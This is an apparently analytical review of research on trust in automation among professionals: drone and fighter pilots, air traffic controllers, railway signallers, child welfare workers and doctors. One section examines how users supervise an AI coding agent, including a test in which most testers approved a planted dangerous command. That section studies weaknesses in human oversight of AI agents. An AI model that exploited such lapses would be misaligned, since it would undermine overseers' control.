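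| Comparison | Effect that a study would detect four times out of five |
|---|---|
| 13 people, each in both conditions | 0.85 |
| 17 people, each in both conditions | 0.72 |
| 24 people, each in both conditions | 0.60 |
| 14 pilots against 14 novices | 1.1 |
| 5 drone operators against 23 others | 1.4 |

An effect of 0.8 is already large by convention. A researcher would need about 200 people to detect an effect of 0.2 just as reliably, even if each person took part in both conditions.

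Suppose a fault in one drone lowers trust in the others by 0.4 points on the seven-point scale, and the changes in individual pilots have a standard deviation of one point. A study of thirteen pilots would find a significant drop only about one time in four. Even if the average change in the sample were zero, the 95 per cent margin of error would be 0.6 points either way. The Air Force result therefore makes a very large contagion effect among such pilots unlikely, but does not rule out a moderate one. Lyons himself told Dolan that the sample was small and that other researchers need to repeat the study.

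Testing each expert many times only partly makes up for a small sample. Thirteen pilots who each judge four drones in six scenarios produce 312 judgements. The repetition gives a better estimate of what each pilot thinks, but conclusions about fighter pilots in general still rest on a sample of thirteen.

The same problem affects the comparison between trust and use in the Army study. Each person had one score for general readiness to trust automation, so the analysis had 17 scores. With that many people, a simple correlation below about 0.48 would not be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and use.

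In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023), 28 participants directed simulated drones in a search for tornado survivors. Only five had worked as a drone pilot or sensor operator. The researchers found no significant difference in performance between people with and without drone experience, and did not analyse experience further. With only five experienced participants, the comparison had a good chance of detecting a benefit from experience only if it was about 1.4 standard deviations or larger. The result is therefore very weak evidence that novices can stand in for operators.

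Small samples of experts are better at revealing common problems than rare ones. If one operator in five misreads a new display, a study of thirteen has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one who does, which is often enough for an engineer to fix the display before anyone flies with it. If none of the thirteen misreads it, the true rate could still be as high as one in five, and a mistake that only one operator in a hundred makes would most likely not appear.

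### Why professionals both underuse and overuse advice

Experiments with doctors seem to conflict on how professionals treat advice. Agarwal and colleagues, in the August 2026 version of their study, found that professional radiologists gained nothing on average from an AI system's predictions. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as if they were independent of their own observations. But doctors in experiments by Vinas and colleagues gave too much weight to a worthless AI classification.

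The two mistakes that Agarwal and colleagues describe can have opposite effects, as a made-up case shows. A radiologist thinks a patient has a 5 per cent chance of having a disease, or odds of 1 to 19. The image contains a shadow that is 16 times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. The odds should therefore rise to 16 to 19, a chance of about 46 per cent.

If the radiologist overlooks the shadow and only the AI system detects it, she should still arrive at 46 per cent. But if she underuses the system's prediction, letting it raise the odds only fourfold, she arrives at odds of 4 to 19, or 17 per cent.

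If she and the system both notice the shadow, the prediction adds no new information, so the right answer is again 46 per cent. If she treats it as independent evidence, she raises the odds 16-fold for what she saw and fourfold for the prediction, which gives odds of 64 to 19, or 77 per cent. She has now overused the advice, although she gave it the same weight as before. Over many patients, the cases where the system helps her and the cases where it misleads her can cancel out.

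The experimenter's choice of advice also determines which mistake can appear. A doctor who always moves 40 per cent of the way from her own estimate towards the advice will settle on 44 per cent if her estimate is 20 per cent and the system's is 80 per cent. That move is too small if the system is right and too large if her first estimate was right. Vinas and colleagues gave all their doctors a useless classification, so any influence it had was overuse, though the same habit would have looked like underuse if the classification had been perfect.

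Professionals also differ in how much relevant experience they can weigh against the advice. A radiologist has years of practice in reading images, and may trust her own judgment more than she should. The doctors in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues had no practice with the invented disease they were treating. This difference would explain why professionals keep to their own view in one study and follow the machine in the other, but the studies differ in too many other ways for a comparison to confirm it. A direct test would give the same doctors good and bad advice on both familiar and invented cases.

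Even when a study measures both mistakes, accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice, the balance between them may be different in a hospital. In a hypothetical study of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, the AI system is wrong in 300. The doctors accept half of the wrong advice, making 150 errors, and reject a fifth of the right advice, making 140, so the two problems look about equally serious.

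In a hospital where the system is wrong in only 20 cases out of 1,000, doctors with the same habits would make 10 errors by accepting wrong advice and 196 by rejecting correct advice. A manager who had read the study might train the doctors to be more sceptical, which would lead them to reject even more correct advice. Real doctors would probably change their habits as they learned how rarely the system fails. Finding out whether patients end up better off takes randomised trials in hospitals.

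## Observation of automation in daily use

Air traffic controllers and railway signallers work with the same automation for years, and their workplaces keep radar tracks, voice recordings and logs of much of what they do. Researchers who study these records, or who sit beside the operators and take notes, can see how people behave after far more exposure than a simulator session allows. But they usually can't give one group a better system than another, which makes causes hard to establish. A radar track also doesn't show whether the controller trusted an alert.

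### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

A conflict alert appears on a controller's radar display when two aircraft seem about to come closer together than the rules allow. Many of these alerts are false. If the cry-wolf effect found in the laboratory also occurs in control centres, it should be strongest in the centres with the most false alerts. Some people had already named this effect as a partial cause of aircraft collisions.

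Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar tracks from around 497 alerts at five American facilities to examine whether false alerts worsened responses to true ones. They worked out from the tracks whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed its path, how long that took, and whether the aircraft lost separation. Forty-seven per cent of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or slower responses to true ones, or more losses of separation.

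The same group's journal article, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), reports 495 alerts, of which 45 per cent were false; the false-alert rate ranged from 28 to 58 per cent. Centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true.

Suppose controllers at two centres leave 80 per cent of false alerts and 10 per cent of true ones unanswered. If 30 of every 100 alerts are false at the first centre and 60 are false at the second, 31 alerts will go unanswered at the first and 52 at the second. Controllers at the second centre will seem to have stopped paying attention, although they respond to true alerts at the same rate as their colleagues at the first.

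At most 44 per cent of alarms were false in the experiments by Dixon and colleagues and by Wickens and Colcombe, and those alarms did weaken compliance. The field alerts were no more trustworthy, so the difference in compliance between laboratory and field must come from something else.

### Acting before the alert

Wickens and colleagues found that controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert came on. Controllers watch traffic on radar continuously and must keep aircraft apart whether or not an alert appears. A controller who has already seen the problem loses little by doubting the alert, whereas an alarm could reveal a failure that the students in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues had overlooked.

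If this explanation is right, controllers should depend more on the system when a conflict is hard to see. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers did rely on it more when the conflict was difficult to visualise, which fits the explanation, but that they also complied with it less. The lower compliance is harder to explain, though controllers may have needed time to work out whether the alert was right. Alerts are most useful for these conflicts, so the absence of a cry-wolf effect overall is less reassuring in these cases.

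Anticipation also makes a cry-wolf effect hard to detect. Suppose that doubt about alerts adds six seconds to a controller's response only when the controller first learns of the conflict from the alert, which happens with one true alert in ten. The average delay across all true alerts is then 0.6 seconds. En route radar, which covers aircraft between airports, updates each position only every 12 seconds, and the track changes only after the controller has spoken to the pilot and the aircraft has begun to turn. Nobody could find an average delay that small in a few hundred radar tracks, yet six seconds might be critical for the two aircraft involved.

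The comparison between facilities is also weak because there were only five. If each facility counts as one observation, the correlation between share of false alerts and response time would have to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant. The researchers did not control which facilities got more false alerts. A centre with dense traffic may have more false alerts but also more watchful controllers, which could hide a cry-wolf effect. At every facility, at least 28 per cent of alerts were false, so the study can't show how controllers would treat alerts that were rarely false.

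### How many alerts are a nuisance

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, commissioned a similar study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined 607 conflict alerts from five en route facilities and 17 terminal facilities, which handle traffic near airports. Analysts listened to radio and telephone recordings from five minutes before to five minutes after each alert, and noted anything a controller said to deal with the conflict.

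Controllers made no recorded response to 62 per cent of en route alerts and 44 per cent of terminal ones. When they did respond, they did so before the alert for 67 per cent of the aircraft. The voice recordings thus support what Wickens and colleagues found in radar tracks. The two studies may not be fully independent, because both cover five en route facilities, possibly the same ones, and the FAA team thanks Christopher Wickens for comments on its data analysis.

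A controller with no recorded response to an alert may still have looked at the aircraft and decided that they would pass safely, or spoken to a colleague at the next desk. About half of the aircraft in the en route alerts were on military, training or other special flights, many of which had arranged their movements with controllers beforehand. And 31 per cent of en route alerts lasted 12 seconds or less, too short for a response to have ended them.

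A slow response is equally ambiguous. When a controller's first action came after the alert and was an instruction to change course, height or speed, the median delay was 88 seconds. In a laboratory this would look like very poor compliance. Allendoerfer and colleagues think controllers were waiting to see how the situation developed.

Estimates of how many alerts are unnecessary depend heavily on the definition. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimate that 62 per cent of en route conflict alerts are unnecessary, which is the share that received no response in the 2007 report. The 2007 report also counts alerts that came after the controller had acted. These make up 67 per cent of the remaining 38 per cent and bring the total to about 87 per cent.

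Allendoerfer's FAA team wants the agency to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority, partly because such alerts may desensitise controllers, but Wickens and colleagues see no need to change the alert algorithms substantially. Wickens's group has the better evidence on desensitisation, because the FAA team counted nuisance alerts without testing whether controllers who had more of them responded worse. But needless alerts also interrupt work, which is a reason to reduce them even if responses to true alerts don't suffer.

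None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the FAA's wider sample led to an operational error, the official term for a loss of separation for which air traffic control is responsible. This result is compatible with a true rate of up to about one error in 500 alerts. The alert is most valuable in the rare case where a controller has overlooked a conflict, and a sample of ordinary working days may not include such a case.

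Alerts can be much less reliable than those in the American studies. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, examined 315 conflict alerts from upper airspace in West Africa over 11 months, or about one a day. Three experienced controllers reviewed the alerts and judged 313 to be false (99.4 per cent, although the paper gives 99.9). In most cases the system had shown one aircraft twice, once from radar and once from the aircraft's own position broadcast, and had treated the two images as a conflict.

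Diack and colleagues also surveyed 26 controllers. Seven said they simply suppressed these alerts, while the other 19 said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it. Controllers may therefore start dismissing alerts when nearly all are false, a situation none of the American centres faced. Two true alerts in 11 months are too few to show whether dismissing alerts leads anyone to miss a real conflict. The airspace had no incidents in that time, perhaps because controllers had other, accurate alarms that warned them earlier.

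### Railway signallers and their software

Balfe and colleagues observed signallers who use Automatic Route Setting (ARS), software that sets each train's route according to the timetable and decides which late train goes first. ARS doesn't show which route it will set next. Signallers rarely turn it off completely. More often they disable it on one stretch of track or set a route before the software does, so they can depend on it to varying degrees, unlike a student in a laboratory experiment who can only switch a pump between manual and automatic.

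The study covered 21 signallers, each with at least five years' experience of ARS. An observer watched them in 24 sessions of 90 minutes at eight workstations, always from 4.30 to 6 pm so that the timetabled traffic at each workstation was the same. Every five seconds she recorded whether the signaller was monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating, or doing something unrelated to signalling, which the researchers call quiet time. This produced more than 1,000 records per session. In a check of the method, two observers agreed on 80 per cent of the codes. After each session, the signallers rated their agreement with 19 statements, such as "I understand how ARS works".

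On average, signallers spent 48 per cent of the time monitoring, 9 per cent intervening and 22 per cent in quiet time. Quiet time ranged from 4 to 66 per cent among individuals, but none left the workstation for as long as three minutes. Although their overall trust in ARS was neutral on average and most thought it less competent than themselves, only one chose to work without it.

To relate behaviour to trust, Balfe and colleagues compared the three signallers at each workstation and sorted them into low, medium and high groups for each activity. The eight who intervened least agreed more strongly with "I trust ARS" than the five who intervened most. They also agreed more strongly that they understood how ARS works and why it makes its decisions, and that it gives explicit information about its intended actions.

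No statement distinguished signallers who monitored a lot from those who monitored little, although Balfe and colleagues had expected people with less trust to watch more closely. With eight signallers in one group and six in the other, the comparison could have missed even a large difference. The coding may also have hidden one, because the observer recorded monitoring only when a signaller was doing nothing else. If a signaller watched the screen while chatting, the observer coded it as quiet time.

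Balfe and colleagues suspect that signallers monitor less when they have someone to talk to. If so, how long a signaller watches the screen may depend more on company than on trust. The observer could have reduced monitoring through her own conversations with signallers, which she recorded as quiet time, or increased it because her presence made them more attentive than usual. The study did not record whether anyone overlooked a problem, so it can't show whether the signallers who monitored least were complacent.

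### Is understanding more important than reliability?

Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding separated the two groups more than reliability or competence did, and suggest that trust in real-world automation "may be fundamentally distinct" from trust in laboratory automation. Their data support this only weakly.

Comparing groups on 19 statements for three activities takes 57 tests. If trust were unrelated to behaviour, about three of these would be significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Balfe and colleagues found nine significant results, seven for intervention and two for quiet time, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them. However, people answer similar statements similarly, so false positives tend to come in clusters, which makes chance harder to rule out than if the tests were independent.

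The researchers did not correct for the number of tests. The strongest result for intervention has a p-value of about 0.016, while a standard correction for the 19 statements alone would require a p-value below 0.0026. That correction is strict when answers are related, but the result for any single statement is still weak evidence.

Signallers who intervened little also agreed more strongly than the other group with the statement "I can rely on ARS to function as it is supposed to". The published test results and group sizes imply a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations on this statement, compared with 1.6 on each of the two statements about understanding. With groups of eight and five, the margin of error on each figure is more than one standard deviation either way, so the 0.2 gap is too small to show that the groups differed more on understanding than on reliability.

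The case for understanding then rests on the fact that two of the three statements about it showed a significant difference, compared with one of the six about reliability and competence. But if three significant results were distributed at random among the nine statements, at least two would concern understanding about 23 per cent of the time.

A single session may not reveal a signaller's habits. The observer watched one signaller twice at the same workstation, on two days when everything ran smoothly, and he intervened far more on one day than on the other. With only five people in the high-intervention group, reclassifying one of them could change the results.

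The largest problem is that all the signallers used the same software, so its performance can't explain differences between them, even if performance matters to them. Statisticians call this restriction of range. The signallers all agreed that ARS performs well under normal conditions, so that answer can't distinguish one group from another. Their answers about whether they could predict what ARS would do varied widely.

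In laboratory experiments, unlike in daily use, reliability often varies a lot between groups, while understanding probably varies little because everyone gets the same brief instructions. Reliability will therefore seem more important.

A standard formula shows how much a restricted range can reduce a correlation:

r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²·u²)

Here r is the correlation between reliability and trust in the laboratory, r′ is the correlation in the field, and u is the standard deviation of reliability in the field divided by that in the laboratory. The formula assumes that the relationship is linear and that other influences on trust vary equally in both places. If the laboratory correlation is 0.7 and reliability varies a quarter as much in the field, the field correlation is 0.24, even though each step up in reliability raises trust by the same amount as in the laboratory. A study would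 need about 135 signallers to have a good chance of detecting a correlation that small, and Balfe and colleagues analysed data from 19.

Their result is better read as answering a narrower question about what distinguishes people who all use the same fairly reliable system. A railway manager may well care more about that question, because she can do little about software that already works in normal conditions but can teach signallers how it makes decisions. Whether such training would reduce interventions is uncertain, because signallers who leave ARS alone may understand it better simply from seeing more of its decisions. The questionnaire also measured only how well signallers thought they understood ARS, and did not test whether they could predict its next route.

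### Wrong risk scores in child welfare

A software fault can create conditions that no researcher would be allowed to set up. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a program to help call workers at its child welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. The program uses public records to give each report a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home scores 18 or more, workers need a supervisor's approval to turn away the report. The county later discovered that the program had miscalculated some of its inputs, so workers had seen some wrong scores.

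De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports from before and after the program's introduction and compared them with the workers' decisions. The workers investigated about 45 per cent of reports in both periods but chose different ones after the program was introduced, so they had not ignored it. They investigated 71 per cent of the reports for which the correct score would have required a supervisor's approval to turn the report away, up from 58 per cent before.

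The workers did not follow wrong scores blindly either. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the reports whose correct score was higher and around 30 per cent of the others. They investigated 66 per cent of all reports that the program flagged as needing approval to turn away, but only 57 per cent of those it flagged by mistake. Scores that were too high affected their decisions less than scores that were too low, except at the top of the scale.

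Like the controllers, the workers had their own information. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records. Some of the errors occurred because database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the program could miss part of a family's history that a worker might still find in the files. The doctors who followed a worthless classification in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues had nothing comparable to check it against.

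These results don't prove that workers noticed the errors. A worker who ignored the score and judged only by the call would also investigate more of the higher-risk families, and would seem to be correcting the program. Among families whose correct scores were highest, workers were about as likely to investigate when the displayed score was far too low as when it was right. The displayed score therefore seems to have made little difference to these decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the rise from 58 to 71 per cent. One possible explanation is that workers had learned from the program which parts of a family's history to look at.

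Conversations can reveal some of the reasons missing from decision records. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores but disregarded those in the middle of the range. If the workers in Allegheny County did the same, they may have overridden wrong scores between 11 and 15 because they gave little weight to any score in that range.

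De-Arteaga and colleagues do not treat agreement with the score as trust, because the score measures only risk, while a worker must also consider whether the county has recently investigated the family and whether it has staff to send.

### Approving and interrupting AI coding agents

Software companies can now record how people supervise AI systems on a larger scale than any observer taking notes could. Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, writes programs and runs commands on a user's computer. By default, it originally asked users to approve each action, but they could choose to let it act without asking.

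According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

A change in how people supervise can lead to both fewer approvals and more interruptions. Someone who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing the next one, while someone who lets it run has to interrupt it. The 9 per cent figure shows that experienced users still watch at least some of the time, but not whether they watch enough, because the logs don't record how many mistakes they let through.

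Anthropic sees the gradual shift towards skipping approval as a sign of growing trust, but concedes that users may partly be changing the default settings to suit their preferences. The users who reach high session counts may also differ from the rest. The data on approvals cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged at least about five a day. Suppose a tenth of new users skip approval in 40 per cent of sessions from the start, and the rest do so in 18 per cent. The average for new users is then about 20 per cent. If only the first group reaches 750 sessions, the average at that point is 40 per cent, although nobody has changed their behaviour. Following the same users from their first session would separate the two explanations.

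A later analysis by Anthropic covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. Because this averages fewer than two sessions per person, the analysis can show what many people do but little about how any one of them changes over time.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, announces a feature that replaces most approvals with an automated check. It reports that users approved 97 per cent of the agent's requests to carry out an action, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users click without reading. The approval rate alone cannot show this, because if one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer still approves 99.9 per cent. The announcement also reports that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed, so they are willing to object when they have an opinion about what it should do.

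Anthropic also ran a test in which the right answer was known. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The share fell from about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session to about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

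The company had an interest in showing that human approval works badly, and the test was closer to a laboratory experiment than to daily use. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and because they were not working on their own projects, a mistake would have had no consequences for them. The decline during a session looks like a growing habit of clicking, but the testers who got through 50 requests may have clicked fastest from the start.

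## Interviews and questionnaires among working operators

Radar tracks and software logs record what operators do but rarely why, and the simplest way to learn their reasons is to ask them. For several years, researchers have put such questions to people who work with a system that takes control of an F-16 fighter from its pilot.

### A system that takes the controls

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often because she is disoriented or has passed out under acceleration. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, by Niedober, Ho and colleagues, describes how the system locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, projects its path and compares that path with the ground ahead. If a crash is imminent, the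 system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and hands control back to the pilot.

Fighters already had ground-warning systems, but a better warning would not have solved the problem. In flight tests, pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit and rated their anxiety. The tests showed that pilots regard a recovery as a nuisance if it starts more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Even an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to respond properly to a warning, so any warning early enough to help will also annoy pilots, who turn off warnings that annoy them. An automatic recovery needs no reaction time, so it can start late enough to avoid being a nuisance.

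The designers ranked three principles: do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, do not impede the mission, and avoid collisions, in that order. In effect, they preferred misses to false alarms, as Dixon and colleagues' results would suggest.

Many pilots were still wary. Koltai, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that fighter pilots train to be self-reliant, and that some people in the Air Force believed flying into the ground "weeds out the weak". Nearly every pilot they interviewed mentioned a colleague who had died in such a crash. Yet several said the system would be good for their colleagues without mentioning their own safety. Lachance (2015) reports in *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* that development began in 1984 and that the Air Force introduced the system in September 2014.

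### Test pilots and engineers

Koltai's team studied 15 experimental test pilots who had a median of 2.5 years' experience with Auto-GCAS. The pilots filled in an online questionnaire and then gave an interview of up to an hour. The researchers also watched test missions and joined the pilots at conferences, meals and social events after work.

The pilots highly valued the absence of nuisance activations. They said Auto-GCAS did not take over before they would have pulled up themselves. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, call avoiding false alarms the main driver of trust, followed by reliability, a display that shows when the system is about to act, and a recovery manoeuvre that pilots already knew. They probably interviewed the same 15 pilots, so their article doesn't independently confirm the first.

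Air traffic controllers, by contrast, seemed to tolerate a great many false alerts. This may be because a controller can ignore a false alert, whereas a pilot's attack fails if a false alarm makes the aircraft suddenly pull up in the middle of it.

Pilots said their respect for the engineers and managers behind Auto-GCAS had increased their trust in it before they ever flew with it. They were also more likely to trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it. Rumours that Auto-GCAS did not work reduced trust, although none of the aircraft that had crashed carried it.

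Eleven pilots marked their trust on a graph, with the system's capability on one axis and their trust on the other. They placed their initial trust below the diagonal, which represented perfect calibration, and their current trust just below it. Koltai and colleagues take this as evidence that experience calibrates trust. However, the pilots rated the system's capability themselves, so the graph shows that they considered themselves well calibrated. A pilot who thinks a mediocre system is excellent, and trusts it accordingly, would also put her mark on the line.

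Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 Auto-GCAS engineers and interviewed 12 of them. The engineers also placed themselves slightly below the line, and said their trust came from test data rather than first impressions. Eighty per cent were comfortable with a system that does the whole job and then tells the human what it did, as were about two-thirds of the test pilots. Niedober and colleagues see this agreement as a sign that operational pilots would accept the system too, but concede that pilots who had not worked on it might resist.

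### Three years with operational pilots

Researchers from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere then studied the system in ordinary squadrons. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises three annual rounds of surveys and interviews with F-16 pilots.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Pilots who had experienced an activation | about 10% | about 20% | about 34% |
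| Trust, in Lyons's summary | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |

Even in the third year, about two-thirds of the pilots had never experienced the system taking over, so most must have learned to trust it from something other than a recovery of their own. Lyons points to confirmed saves and the stories pilots told about them. The first save came early, over Syria, and he calls it a strong boost to trust. The tipping point was the rescue of a student pilot, which pilots could watch on video.

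In the first-year interviews for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017), pilots attributed the system's faults to hardware problems, and activations did not harm its reputation. In Muir and Moray's simulated dairy, by contrast, even a harmless fault lowered trust. A student running a simulated pump can judge it by little except the fault itself, whereas a pilot can hear from others that a faulty part caused the error.

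Nuisance activations affected trust less than the test pilots' accounts suggest. In the second year, operational pilots' trust rose even though they grew more concerned about a new kind of nuisance. By the third year, a fix was on the way, and pilots understood the problem well enough to predict it.

Two chevrons move in from the sides of the pilot's head-up display and meet when the system takes over. Test pilots disagreed about whether to show them by default, because a pilot could use them to judge how close to the ground she dared to fly. By the third year, as some had feared, squadrons had made the chevrons part of training and operations for strafing (firing at ground targets from the air). This may have made strafing safer or bolder, but it is impossible to tell which from the interviews.

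An experimenter can fit some of these influences into an hour. She can make a simulated system take over too early, show participants a video of a save, or, as Koltai and colleagues propose, show the chevrons to only half the participants and record how low everyone flies. But a lone participant has no squadron where the story circulates for two years, no opinion of the engineers, and no commander to decide for her, as in the F-16 units that flew with Auto-GCAS switched off in the first year. An hour is also too short for a reputation to change. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) drew on more than 200 hours of flight tests between 2021 and 2023 to trace how trust changes, which models that only list its causes leave out.

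The rise in trust over the three years is hard to explain because several things changed at once. While the stories spread, pilots also practised with a related function that lets them trigger the recovery manoeuvre themselves, and the system entered the training curriculum. No comparable squadron went without the video, so how much it contributed is unknown.

Part of the rise could also come from a change in which pilots answered. Lyons does not report whether the same pilots took part each year. In the most extreme case, 77 of the first 142 pilots already trusted the system highly and only those 77 replied in the third year, so trust would look universal although nobody had changed their mind. This is unlikely, since the interviews also recorded more knowledge and more direct experience each year, but a smaller effect of this kind is quite possible.

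Several publications use data from the 142 pilots in the first survey. *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016) examined the sources of the pilots' trust. *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* (Richardson, 2017) and *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) modelled their use of Auto-GCAS. The 2019 paper found a strong link between how useful pilots thought the system was and how much they used it. These results count as one sample because they all come from the same pilots.

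The link between usefulness and use may also look stronger than it is, because the same questionnaire measures both. A pilot who likes the system may answer every question favourably. If this goodwill accounts for a quarter of the variance in each answer, the two answers will correlate at 0.25 even if use and usefulness are otherwise unrelated.

### What a trust questionnaire measures

The most widely used questionnaire is the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. People rate statements such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive" from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Researchers reverse the ratings for the negative items, then average all 12 to get each person's score.

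McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested the scale on 540 Americans recruited online. Each person read a short description of an AI application, such as a self-driving car or an assistant that helps choose a mobile phone plan. In the first study the application performed well or badly, and in the second it acted with or without integrity. Trust scores were 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations higher for the better version. In statistical models that also included people's age, gender, education and general readiness to trust, the scores were the strongest predictor of whether people said they would use the application. The full models explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in those intentions.

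Twelve questions are too many to answer repeatedly during a task, so McGrath and colleagues built a version with three statements: that the respondent is confident in the AI assistant, that it is reliable, and that she can trust it. In two further studies with 362 people, the short version also distinguished good assistants from bad ones and predicted intentions about as well as the full scale.

The short version is highly consistent, but this has a drawback. Researchers usually measure consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of items, k, and their average correlation with one another, r:

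α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

In the third study, alpha was 0.95 for the twelve items and 0.97 for the three, which implies an average correlation of about 0.61 among the twelve and about 0.92 among the three. Answering the short scale is therefore close to answering the same question three times. The scale measures that one response precisely, but it can't be used to distinguish between the different things an operator might trust a system to do.

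When Niedober and colleagues asked engineers to mark on a graph how much pilots trusted Auto-GCAS, one engineer made two marks, one for trust that the system would save the aircraft and the other for trust that it would not interfere with the mission. A pilot who is sure of the first but doubts the second has no good way to answer the questionnaire item "I can trust the system".

The validation also has limits that McGrath and colleagues partly acknowledge. Participants read about an application without using it, and reported only what they intended to do. The twelve items split into two groups, which may reflect trust and distrust, or may only reflect that people respond differently to negatively worded statements.

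### Do pilots and students read the questions alike?

If students give a system an average trust score of 5 and pilots give it 4, the pilots may trust it less, or they may trust it equally but use the scale differently. The test pilots in Koltai's study described healthy scepticism as part of their training, and someone trained that way might never give any machine a 7.

A scale has measurement invariance if people in different groups who have the same level of trust give the same answers on average. A simple model of an answer makes the requirement precise:

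rating = a + b × trust + error

Here a is the rating someone with no trust would give, and b is how much the rating rises with each unit of trust. Researchers can compare average scores between students and pilots only if each item has the same a and the same b in both groups.

Suppose trust runs from 0 to 10, and students and pilots both have a trust of 6, which falls to 2 after the system fails. The table shows what they would report under different assumptions.

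| | Rating before the failure | Rating after the failure | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (a = 2, b = 0.5) | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Pilots with a lower a (a = 1, b = 0.5) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Pilots with a lower a and b (a = 1, b = 0.25) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

If only the constant a differs between the groups, the pilots wrongly appear to trust the system less than the students do, but researchers can still compare how much each group's rating fell. If the slope b also differs, that comparison is misleading too. When the pilots' slope is half the students', their trust appears to have fallen half as far, although both groups lost the same amount.

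Researchers can test for invariance by fitting this kind of model to both groups twice, once with a and b free to differ between the groups and once with both forced to be equal. If the second model fits clearly worse, the groups read the items differently. The test usually needs at least one or two hundred people in each group, far more than the 15 test pilots. McGrath and colleagues' validation can't provide this test either, because they recruited members of the public and no separate group of operators.

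A difference in scores between students and professionals is therefore ambiguous, though the pattern of answers sometimes helps explain it. In Pak and Rovira's study, a device's reliability clearly affected the students' trust but not the cadets'. If the cadets had simply tended to give low ratings, they would have rated reliable and unreliable devices lower alike, and the gap between the two would have remained. The cadets were also not reluctant to use the whole scale, since their ratings varied widely with what a device did. It is therefore unlikely that the results differed because the two groups read the scale differently.

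The same problem arises when one group answers the same question at different times. In the first year of the Auto-GCAS study, pilots knew little about the system, and many were confused. Two years later they understood it. A pilot who calls the system "reliable" in the first year may mean that she has heard nothing bad about it. Two years later, she may mean that it doesn't activate when she is strafing. Her rating could rise or fall because she now means something different by "reliable".

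### Questions for cockpits and battlefields

Ranes, Wilkins and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in Automation Measures for Aeromedical Settings*, reviewed ten years of literature on questionnaires, physiological recordings and behavioural measures of trust. Research scientists rated the quality of the studies, and military pilots judged whether each measure would suit their environment. The review recommends 28 measures, recommends another 23 with caution and rejects six. The shortlist is useful, but a pilot's opinion that a measure would work in a cockpit is weaker evidence than a trial there, and the review calls for such tests.

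The US Army decided that general questionnaires left out what mattered in battle. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, note that researchers had validated the existing scales mainly on civilians or on young personnel with little experience of soldiers' work. With advice from experienced soldiers, they wrote questions that compare an AI system with a "battle buddy" on matters such as staying concealed, providing covering fire and not killing soldiers on one's own side.

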